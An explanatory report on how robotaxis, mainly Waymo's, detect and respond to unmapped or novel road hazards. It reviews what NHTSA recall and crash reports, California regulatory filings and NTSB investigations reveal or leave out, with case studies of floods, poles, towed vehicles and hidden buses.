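# What robotaxi encounters with unmapped hazards teach about novelty detection in autonomous agents

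## How does a robotaxi decide what to do, and what counts as a novel hazard?

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it are called its automated driving system. Several companies now sell robotaxi rides, mostly in the United States and China. On the road, the cars encounter things their makers did not fully foresee, such as flooded streets, lanes that a crew closed an hour ago, a pickup truck hanging at an odd angle behind a tow truck, and traffic lights without power.

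Robotaxis that meet unmapped hazards face a general problem in artificial intelligence. Developers train and test a system on one set of situations, and sooner or later it meets a novel one, meaning one that differs from them in a way that affects what it should do. The system has to notice the difference, switch to a safe behavior and, in some cases, ask a human for help. General-purpose AI agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out varied multi-step tasks, face the same problem. Robotaxis are a good case to study because their mistakes happen on public streets and leave records, such as the recall reports that makers file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

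### The fleets in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. It had 4,000 cars in October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service covers 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In California alone, its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

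Mileage matters more than the number of cars for studying rare hazards. In February, when the fleet had 3,000 cars, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported more than four million miles of driving a week. At that rate, the fleet would meet a once-in-a-million-miles hazard about four times a week. The fleet has since grown by a third.

Tesla's working fleet is harder to count because a registered car may not yet carry passengers. In mid-November, the Texas vehicle register listed 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to the Chinese news report *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (IT之家, 2026). *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the register held 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat model without a driver's position, but riders had logged only 518 of them.

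In China, Pony.ai reported that it had 2,768 robotaxis on September 30 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year (Pony AI, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026). Its competitor WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July (虎嗅网, *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and had reached 30 cities by October (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026), though it was still only testing in some of them, including London.

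### A branch in the road

Suppose a large branch fell in a storm overnight and now lies across the right-hand lane of a residential street. A Waymo car with a passenger turns into the street. The example follows Waymo's design because the company has described its software in some detail.

Before opening service in an area, Waymo maps its lane markers, stop signs, curbs and crosswalks. The car matches this stored map against live sensor data to work out exactly where it is. The map shows an open lane, so the branch is an unmapped hazard, meaning a danger on the route that the map does not show, whether or not its type is familiar. Its absence from the map alone should not cause trouble. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input beside the sensors, a sort of memory that frees the onboard computer to work on whatever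 has changed.

Three kinds of sensor then pick up the branch. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional outline of something low and irregular where the map has flat road. Cameras capture the colour and texture of the bark and leaves. Radar measures distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain and fog. The overlap is deliberate, as Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited, which could easily happen the morning after a storm.

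Next the software turns these signals into objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on Waymo's research papers and an interview with its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, describes three neural networks that share the work. A fast one, the sensor fusion encoder, matches lidar measurements to camera pixels and splits the scene into dozens of separate objects. It probably stores each object as a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than set by a programmer. Some of those numbers would mark whether the object is a fire truck, a stop sign or a tree trunk. The article infers this from a 2024 Waymo paper, as the company gave few details about its commercial cars. If the inference is right, a fallen branch need not fit any predefined category, and its numbers can be close to those of a trunk.

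A slower network, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, processes the whole scene. It could in principle connect the branch with the debris on the street and the resident dragging tree limbs to the curb. Waymo uses it for hints about rare situations but does not let it steer by itself, because such models respond too slowly and estimate positions poorly. They also sometimes miss objects or detect ones that are not there.

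Next, the software predicts several paths that each nearby person or vehicle might take, with different likely movements for a cyclist than for a car. The branch will stay where it is, but it can change how others move. An oncoming van may drift toward the middle of the road, and a cyclist ahead may swing out to get round the branch.

The third network, the world decoder, combines all this and picks an action. The car could stop, roll over the thinner end, or steer around the branch by crossing the centre line. A separate safety layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. A human driver would cross the centre line without much thought once the road was clear, but a rigid check on lane rules could rule out this path even if it were the most sensible one. Waymo's description doesn't cover how the layer treats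 such cases.

If the situation is ambiguous, the system can send a request to a human at the company. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how that person sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The human may answer a question (such as whether a lane is closed), tell the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path around the branch. The car keeps control throughout. In a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, Waymo wrote that the software can reject a path it finds unsafe, and gave the example of a car that did not take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If the car stops and cannot get going again, Waymo sends roadside staff to drive it away.

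These stages are less separate than a step-by-step account suggests. Waymo trains its three networks together, so errors in the final decision also adjust the earlier parts, and Tesla has replaced its older modular code with what it describes as one network that does the whole job. The stages are still useful for investigating a failure. Waymo's engineers can check whether the sensor fusion encoder's output picked out the branch, which is harder to establish with a single large network.

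### Four terms

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which a driving system is approved to operate. The term comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that supplies most of the field's vocabulary. The standard's own definition, which ACT Research quotes, refers to the conditions a system was designed for and leaves approval to regulators. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles grants that approval, as it did for an expansion recorded in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002 (Tier 2)* (2024). Robotaxis belong to the standard's Level 4, and AVSC, an industry consortium, describes Level 4 vehicles as needing no human intervention inside their domain. The domain specifies conditions rather than events, so a robotaxi can still encounter a fallen branch on an approved street at an approved time and in approved weather.

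Fallback is what a system does when it cannot or should not continue its task as planned. For a robotaxi, that mostly means slowing down, pulling over or stopping. Some fallbacks respond to broken equipment. Waymo's cars, for example, carry a second computer that stops the vehicle if the first one fails. A fallen branch triggers no equipment alerts because every component still works, so the system has to detect from the scene itself that its plan no longer works.

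The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it cannot continue the trip. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives the SAE version, in which the stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. How safe the stop must be is disputed, and the legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has called for the standard to set a minimum.

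A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who answers queries from the car or suggests a path. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven American operators in 2026, says this help includes clarifying how the system should handle a confusing situation. In remote driving, by contrast, the person controls the steering and speed directly. Waymo told Markey that it does not use remote driving, while Tesla said its staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

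### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

People often describe a robotaxi's trouble by saying that it met something "new", and the word covers at least three different things.

A hazard may be missing from the map but still be familiar. Waymo gives the example of a temporary stop sign at a roadworks. The sign is unmapped but not novel, because a driving system knows stop signs well and should respond to this one as it would to any other. Companies build for this case from the start, since a system that handled only mapped hazards would quickly become useless.

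Or the car may recognise every object in view but not the arrangement. Waymo gives the example of a construction site with an atypical layout of traffic cones. The software recognises each cone but may not be able to tell which lane the cones are meant to close, which it must work out before driving on. The problem has little to do with whether the cones are on the map, since even a mapped traffic light that the car has passed many times can cause similar trouble when a power cut turns it off. How familiar an arrangement is also depends on what surrounds it. In 2024 Waymo listed a crossing guard directing traffic among the common scenarios its cars could handle, but in 2026 it used a police officer giving hand signals at a crash site to illustrate situations far outside its standard training data.

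The remaining possibility is a type of object that never appeared in training. People tend to imagine this when they hear "novel hazard", but it is the hardest kind to document, because an outsider would need to know everything the training data contained. In a hypothetical case, a giant parade balloon comes loose and settles across an avenue. Its novelty may matter less than it seems, because lidar would still measure a large object blocking the lane, and stopping would still be right, whatever the object is. Novelty becomes a problem if the right action depends on what the object is, for instance whether it will blow away in a minute or whether somebody is trapped underneath.

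The fallen branch is unmapped. Its type is probably familiar, since trees line many streets, but a branch across a lane is an unusual arrangement. It counts as novel if training covered too few blocked lanes for the system to respond well, even if the system recognizes it as a branch. Whether a hazard is unmapped, unfamiliar in type or unusually arranged also affects which remedy can work. Faster map updates help with closed roads but not with a confusing set of cones. Out-of-distribution detection methods, which flag inputs unlikely to come from the same source as the training data, might catch the balloon but miss the cones, because each cone looks ordinary.

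### Where a response can fail

Between the branch and a safe outcome there are four points at which things can go wrong.

1. The car does not register the hazard. The branch is thin and bare, too few laser pulses come back from it, and the software treats the lane as empty.
2. The car misjudges what the hazard means. The software detects something in the lane but takes it for loose leaves that it can drive through. The error can also run the other way, as when a car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag.
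3. The car chooses the wrong action. It has worked out that a heavy object blocks the lane, and then it pulls out in front of the oncoming van, or halts where a fire engine needs to pass.
4. Help does not come, or is wrong. The car stops and sends a request, and either nobody answers in time or the remote assistant misreads the video and suggests a bad path.

After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo cars standing in intersections and traffic lanes, Smith suggested three explanations: the outage had cut the wireless link, the cars were rejecting whatever the remote assistants proposed, or requests had piled up faster than staff could handle them. The first two were speculation, but Waymo's account supports the third. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars got through more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, but some also sent requests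 for confirmation, and the spike in requests created a backlog. The software already had the correct rule for the situation, but a check that Waymo had added for safety still brought cars to a standstill.

An early failure can also prevent later safeguards from being used. Waymo's remote assistants do not watch the cars continuously; they respond when the system sends a request. A car sends no request if it fails to detect the branch or confidently mistakes it for leaves. Waymo also does not intend remote assistance for avoiding collisions in real time, which it leaves to the onboard software. The first three failures can look the same to a bystander, since the car may hit the branch in each case. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the software detected and how it interpreted it.

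## What do the public records show, and what do they leave out?

Companies keep most of that evidence private. The public sees only what appears in five sets of American records, none of them designed to study novelty. Companies file recall reports and crash reports with NHTSA, test data with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and service data with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adds its own investigations.

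### Recall reports

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must file a recall report with NHTSA. Driving software counts as equipment, so a recall may not require a trip to a workshop. Waymo owns all its cars and can change their software or permitted routes remotely.

The company decides whether a defect exists, sometimes after NHTSA has started asking questions, so a recall's filing date doesn't reliably show when the problem began or ended. In December 2024, Waymo finished installing software that reduced collisions with chains and gates, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Its safety board decided on the recall in May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations.

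The form has fields for the number of vehicles, the defect, the danger it poses, its cause, the chronology and the remedy. The cause would be the most useful for understanding how a car handled a hazard, but Waymo gave none in two recent recalls. The field is marked "NR", for "not reported", in the chains-and-gates report and is blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns flooded roads. The chronology in the flooding report helps a little, because Waymo wrote there that a car had detected the floodwater and driven on at reduced speed. The company did not explain why the software went ahead.

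### Crash reports

NHTSA collects crash reports under a Standing General Order first issued in June 2021. The order applies to companies the agency names, which numbered 106 as of May 2026. It covers both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under human supervision. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

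A robotaxi company must report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag inflated, any vehicle was towed away, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports other crashes monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. If the damage is likely to be less, it must report the crash only if its car was the sole vehicle involved or hit something. This rule is meant to exclude many cases in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi. The deadlines apply even if the company has only an unverified allegation of a crash. It can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late or untruthful report.

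The order defines a crash as a physical impact, which excludes events such as a robotaxi blocking an intersection for half an hour because its software cannot interpret the scene. The company has to report such a blockage only if it contributes, or allegedly contributes, to somebody else's collision.

Most of the report form consists of fixed fields, such as the damage and the car's movement before impact. A reader is most likely to learn from the free-text narrative that the car had met an oddly towed truck or a strange layout of cones. But companies may ask to keep three fields confidential: the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Somebody studying novelty would most want to read those three. NHTSA limits the redactions by telling companies to bracket only the specific words they consider confidential, and it can refuse a request.

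Several organisations have asked NHTSA to collect more data. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, the agency answered fourteen public comments on renewing the order and left it unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses or successful automated interventions because they would add to the companies' paperwork. It also rejected requests for total mileage, finer categories of operating conditions and independent verification. NHTSA sees the order as an early-warning mechanism that shows which crashes deserve a closer look, and investigators can demand the rest later. This is a reasonable way to find defects with limited staff, but it means the data cannot support what NHTSA calls "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may reopen the argument over what companies must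 report.

### California's disengagement figures

Since 2014, California had also required companies to report disengagements during testing. Each year they listed the times a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Outsiders often reduced each company's list to one number, the average distance between disengagements.

The latest figures, which are probably also the last, cover December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles for that period. This is about twice the previous year's total of 4,498,066, which included 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without one, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The 2026 announcement gives no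 total for disengagements and describes the reasons for them only as "a technology failure or other concern", though the individual company reports describe the circumstances and locations.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, pointed out that Nuro, which is working with Uber on a robotaxi service, averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Disengagements became about three times as frequent, but the figures alone don't show whether Nuro's software got worse. The same drop could appear if Nuro had moved its tests to harder streets, tried out less mature software or told its safety drivers to step in sooner.

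Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. If two companies have identical software, but one tests downtown at rush hour and tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while the other tests on wide suburban roads and tells them to wait, the first will report far more disengagements. A reader may well conclude that its software is worse. The California DMV cautions that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all driving under commercial permits, so a company with a large commercial service reports disengagements only for its test driving.

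Early takeovers by safety drivers also make novelty harder to study, because nobody sees what the software would have done on its own. The car may have missed the hazard or been about to handle it well.

### What the 2026 rules change

California dropped disengagement reports in a set of rules approved on April 28, 2026, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for routine reasons with little bearing on safety. Narrower measures replace the old one:

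- Companies testing with a safety driver report system failures every month. A failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from driving reliably, and it counts only if the driver took over in response.
- Companies running driverless cars report immobilizations, with the time, the place, the speed limit and whether a human had to drive the car. Advice from a remote assistant does not count as manual intervention.
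- Companies report hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. The threshold is a loss of at least 3 metres per second, about 7 mph, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
- Companies report the miles they drive, in testing and in commercial service.

The braking reports come closest to a record of near misses. A company must state what type of object its software recognised when the car braked, which is direct evidence of how the system classified the hazard. A reader who knows that a car braked hard for a plastic bag can see the error if the report lists a pedestrian. But the reader may have to guess what was in the road, because the department dropped an earlier plan to make companies describe the factors behind each event.

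The requirement also doesn't cover commercial service, which accounts for most robotaxi driving. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commercial robotaxi operator submits quarterly data on immobilizations and mileage, copies of its federal crash reports, and a copy of any recall report on the day it files one. It submits no routine braking reports, so a commercial car that stops just short of a hanging cable won't appear in these filings unless it gets stuck.

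System-failure reports have no category for unfamiliar situations. Software can misread a row of cones while every component works as designed, and it is unclear whether that counts as a malfunction or degradation. If it does, the company chooses among listed causes: software, hardware, the actions of other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, construction, lost communication, other emergencies, and collisions. The company could defensibly file the misread cones under software or construction, and a researcher's count for each category would depend on that choice. The plain-language description filed with the category may be more useful.

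The department can ask for much more than the routine forms contain. After an incident, it can request video, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. After a collision, it can also request sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds, including braking and steering commands and footage showing which objects the software was tracking. Companies must preserve collision data for three years. An investigator could use this material to determine whether the car failed to detect a branch or misclassified it as loose leaves. But the department has to ask for the material, and California's trade-secret exemptions can keep it from the public.

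### Two bodies that ask their own questions

The CPUC licenses paid rides in California. Companies send it trip data and advice letters, in which they ask to start or change a service. These filings show how much the fleets drive and where, but are much less useful for working out why a car got stuck. The commission can question a company in public but may not get an answer. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* describes a conference held the month after the San Francisco power cut, where Waymo's representative declined to disclose how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret.

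The NTSB, an independent federal agency, does not collect routine filings from robotaxi companies. It picks a small number of crashes or incidents, gathers evidence from the vehicle and the company, determines a probable cause and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. Its reports can take more than a year, but they contain detail that the other records lack. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software had classified her in the last seconds before the crash, switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. An ordinary crash form has no place to record such a sequence. The NTSB's cases are far from typical, however, because it chooses the gravest or most instructive events.

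### The missing successes

No form in any of these schemes has a field for novelty. Adding one would be difficult because whoever filled it in would need to know what the software's training had covered and how different a scene must be to count as novel. The most important cases, in which the system fails to detect that a scene is unfamiliar, would also be the easiest to miss. The system would log an ordinary drive, and the company would learn otherwise only if something went wrong afterwards.

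Records of successful handling are almost as hard to find. No rule requires a company to report that a robotaxi detected deep water and took another street, or that it asked a remote assistant about a closed lane and got a correct answer in ten seconds. In a rare exception, Waymo chose to publish the number of dark traffic lights its cars got through during the power cut, after its stalled cars had made the news. It kept the number of stalled cars confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a success rate.

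### Waymo's crash comparison

Supporters of robotaxis often respond to stories about strange failures with a safety statistic. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Waymo compares its injury crash rate with one for human drivers. To get its own rate, it divides the injury crashes it reports under the Standing General Order, whoever was at fault, by its driverless miles. It bases the human rate on police crash records and traffic estimates for the places it serves, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and raising the crash count to allow for unreported crashes.

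These results call for caution because Waymo supplies the mileage, does the analysis and profits from the result. Waymo replies that it publishes its data and methods, and that outsiders can compare its crash count with NHTSA's public files. California's new mileage reports should also allow a partial check on the miles. The correction for unreported crashes is harder to check because nobody knows exactly how many minor injuries go unrecorded, and a high estimate makes the robotaxis look safer by comparison. Waymo has also found large reductions in serious injuries and air-bag deployments, and those comparisons depend less on that estimate.

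Conditions also differ in ways that weighting by location does not correct. Robotaxis are recent, well-maintained cars, and their operator can call them in before a storm, while people still have to drive home. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million vehicle miles, so about three deaths would be expected over the distance in question. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole 82% gap, and Waymo's cars probably do injure fewer people per mile on the routes where they run.

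Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes over 270 million miles doesn't show that its cars detect novelty well, because novel hazards contribute so little to the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over those miles and Waymo had 180. Suppose also that the cars met a truly novel hazard once every million miles, failed to notice half of them, and had an injury crash in one out of twenty such failures. That makes 270 encounters, 135 failures and about seven injury crashes. If the cars had noticed every novel hazard and responded safely, the reduction would have risen only from 82% to about 83%.

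Much of the safety gain may come from ordinary driving, because a computer doesn't drink, text or fall asleep. Injury figures also leave out some of the worst responses to novelty. A car that stops in front of a fire station because it cannot interpret the scene counts as having avoided a crash.

### What the cases can support

One well-documented event is enough to establish that a type of failure exists. The flood report shows that a car can detect deep water and drive on, and this remains true however many miles are driven safely. Records can also suggest a mechanism, especially if they describe what the software detected before it acted, as the NTSB's did after the Tempe crash. Several similar events strengthen the evidence for a mechanism, although they may share a cause that the company has not disclosed.

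NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains and gates, and NHTSA's recall report lists nine more that the company disclosed later, at least one of which happened after the agency's letter. That makes at least sixteen collisions, but we can't calculate how often the cars fail at gates because Waymo has not published how many they approached. If they made 16,000 approaches, the rate would be one in a thousand, which would call for keeping the cars away from gates, but if they made 1.6 million, it would be one in a hundred thousand, and a software update might be enough.

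Without that denominator, even trends within one company are unreliable. The amended order of June 2025 stopped requiring companies to report some minor crashes, mostly ones in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi. If a company's total fell that summer, its software may have improved, its cars may have met fewer hazards, or it may have had to report fewer of its crashes.

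## Did the cars fail to see the hazard, or see it and misjudge it?

Six recalls contain enough detail to judge whether a car missed a hazard, misjudged it, chose the wrong action or got no useful help. Waymo filed five, and Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in 2024, filed the sixth. The companies don't use these categories, so sorting the recalls into them takes some inference. In at least four of the six, the car had detected what it hit or drove into.

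### Water on a 40 mph road

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water", slowed down and carried on. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio (2026).

So the software detected the hazard. The word "potentially" makes it harder to tell whether the software misjudged the water or chose the wrong action. If it gave deep water a probability of 10%, slowing down for what was probably a large puddle might have been reasonable, and the mistake was in the estimate. The mistake was in the choice of action if the software gave deep water a probability of 90% and the car drove in anyway.

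Waymo's description of the defect suggests that the car made a bad choice rather than misjudged the water's depth. The description covers only "higher speed roadways", where a car may slow for a flooded lane without stopping, but an error in judging depth should turn up on slow streets as well. Perhaps the software weighed the water against the danger of stopping in front of fast traffic. Distance could also explain why the defect is limited to faster roads. Braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph, against about 21 metres from 25 mph. At 53 metres, a roof sensor views the water at an angle of about two degrees and can detect little about its depth. But the car could have kept braking as it got closer.

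The same day, Waymo changed its weather rules and maps to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This narrowed the operational design domain for all 3,791 vehicles in the recall and made them less likely to encounter floodwater, but it did not address what a car would do if it reached the water. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report because the company had not yet supplied a final remedy.

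Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026), and several Waymo cars got stuck. The company said the flooding had started before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. Such alerts are only one of Waymo's inputs, but the episode shows that any restriction based on forecasts helps only if the warning arrives before the flooding. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

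One of the stranded passengers, Rachael Knudsen, was a videographer for the same newspaper. Her car got stuck three times in one trip:

- It tried to pull over for safety and picked a flooded church parking lot.
- About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked, and stood there for five to ten minutes before getting out on its own.
- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although the left-hand lane had less water and other cars were getting through.

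The parking lot looks like a poor choice of fallback, since it led the car to more water. The water on the road near Morehouse is the best candidate for a hazard that the car did not detect at all. The San Antonio car had slowed down, but this one apparently did not. Knudsen concluded that it could not sense the water ahead. But a car that detected the water and judged it shallow would also have kept its speed, and a passenger could not tell the difference.

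Waymo's later changes went beyond restrictions. *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (CultureMap San Antonio, 2026) reports that when Waymo resumed service in the city in September, it had adjusted its weather alerts and updated the software to detect floodwater better and navigate accordingly. It is unclear whether these updates are the final remedy that Waymo promised in May. The recall came before the Atlanta flood, and Waymo carried out the interim remedy by changing where and when the cars could drive, so the article is wrong that Waymo pulled all 3,791 vehicles off the road after that flood.

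The updates did not end the problem. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in the city on November 18 because they could not get through flooded streets. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in an incident register based on press reports, describes one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. These reports don't establish whether the new software failed. A car that drove into deep water would have repeated the San Antonio mistake, but one that stopped at the edge would have detected the water and responded cautiously, even if it then blocked traffic.

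### A utility pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision to happen:

1. The pole stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface.
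2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over beside it.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and steer clear.

Waymo did not define "damage score", but the score presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. A driving system needs such an estimate to drive over a paper bag but brake for a concrete block. Software can't score an object it hasn't detected, so the car must have detected the pole and misjudged how much harm hitting it would do.

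The remaining conditions suggest how such an error could stay hidden. A car driving down the middle of the alley would have passed the pole safely. A hard edge on the map would have kept the car away from the pole even if the pole's score was low, and a dustbin beside the pole might have done the same. Waymo's cars may therefore have given many poles low scores before a car hit one.

We can only infer how far the error extended. The software may have recognised utility poles correctly but used a wrong setting that marked all of them as harmless to hit. Or it may have misjudged only this pole, because of its shape or the angle of approach. Waymo defined the defect as covering any "pole or pole-like permanent object", which fits a general error better, but a cautious company might choose the same wording after a single odd result.

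By June 6, Waymo had given all 672 affected vehicles new software and a map with hard edges near such poles. The map change works even if the software still misjudges a pole, but only for poles that Waymo knows about. The cars would have to rely on the software to avoid a newly installed pole until the next map update.

### Chains and gates

Waymo explained its sixteen collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers much less precisely. It told NHTSA that the cause was either how the software had detected the barrier or how it had responded, which could mean a missed hazard, a misjudged one, a wrong action or a mixture. A chain across a driveway is thin and may return few laser pulses, so a car could plausibly miss it. A closed gate is much harder to miss, but software might detect one and still predict that it would open. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo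 was similarly vague about why cars entered freeway construction zones, citing wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone.

Engineers can know about a type of hazard for months or years before their cars can handle it. Waymo wrote that it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and was working on software updates, when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. The last reported collision came seven months later, on December 11, when Waymo was five weeks into installing the new software and two weeks from finishing. Waymo did not state which version that car was running, and claimed only that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions.

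### A pickup that did not follow its tow truck

The clearest case of an unusual arrangement occurred in Phoenix on December 11, 2023, when a tow truck drove straight ahead in a turn lane while pulling a pickup backwards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the trouble to the pickup's rearmost axle, whose wheels pointed to one side. Since the pickup was facing backwards, these would have been its front wheels, which steer. The pickup therefore rolled at an angle, with part of its body in the next lane.

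A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and neither caused injuries.

Waymo said the software may have incorrectly predicted the pickup's motion, but did not say what the prediction was. A plausible guess is that the software predicted the pickup would swing back into line behind the truck, as a trailer does after a turn, and so clear the lane. Whatever it predicted, the software had to detect the pickup first, so it misjudged the hazard rather than failing to see it.

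Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", which is probably true per mile, but that understates the risk of repeated errors once a fleet meets one. If one in ten human drivers would have misjudged the pickup, and each judged it independently, the chance of two in a row misjudging it would be one in a hundred. Two cars with the same software are far from independent, so if the first misjudges a configuration, a second that approaches in a similar way probably will too. The filing mentions no warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet, although there were several minutes to send one.

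Waymo began installing a fix on December 20, nine days after the collisions, and finished on January 12. The recall covered 444 vehicles.

### When part of the scene goes out of view

Two further cases involve information that a car had and then lost.

On March 23, 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has a flexible joint between its two sections. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise reported that the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The bus then moved into the car's lane, and its rear section hid the front one. When the bus braked, the rear section was in view and slowing down, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and would pull the rear section along. The car therefore braked too late.

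The car misjudged the hazard because it relied on an old estimate when better evidence was available. The bus was not unusual, since articulated buses run in San Francisco every day. Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, and removed it two days afterwards by updating all its vehicles, which numbered 300 at the time of the crash.

Waymo's recall in November 2026 seems to involve the opposite mistake. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a car that followed an officer's directions at an intersection and then had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. These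 accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of the officer and set off again as though the order had lapsed. If so, it interpreted the signal correctly and then chose the wrong action. In a similar earlier recall, cars stopped for school buses and then moved off too soon, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished the traffic-officer update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles.

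A simple rule about memory would not fix both problems. If software kept its last estimate of hidden things for longer, it would handle the officer better and the bus worse. How long it should keep an estimate depends on what has gone out of view, because an officer's order to stop holds until the officer changes it, while a bus can change speed within a second.

### Hazards that may not have registered

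None of the six recalls clearly describes a car that failed to see a hazard at all, though some of the collisions with chains may be such cases. The other possible cases are accidents that outsiders know about only from photographs, witnesses and brief company statements.

The first accident happened in March 2023, when two Cruise cars in San Francisco drove through caution tape after a storm and got tangled in fallen trolley wires. That August, another Cruise car drove into freshly poured concrete and sank in. The third accident happened in Chongqing, China, in August 2025, when a Baidu Apollo Go car fell into a construction pit with a passenger, who was unhurt.

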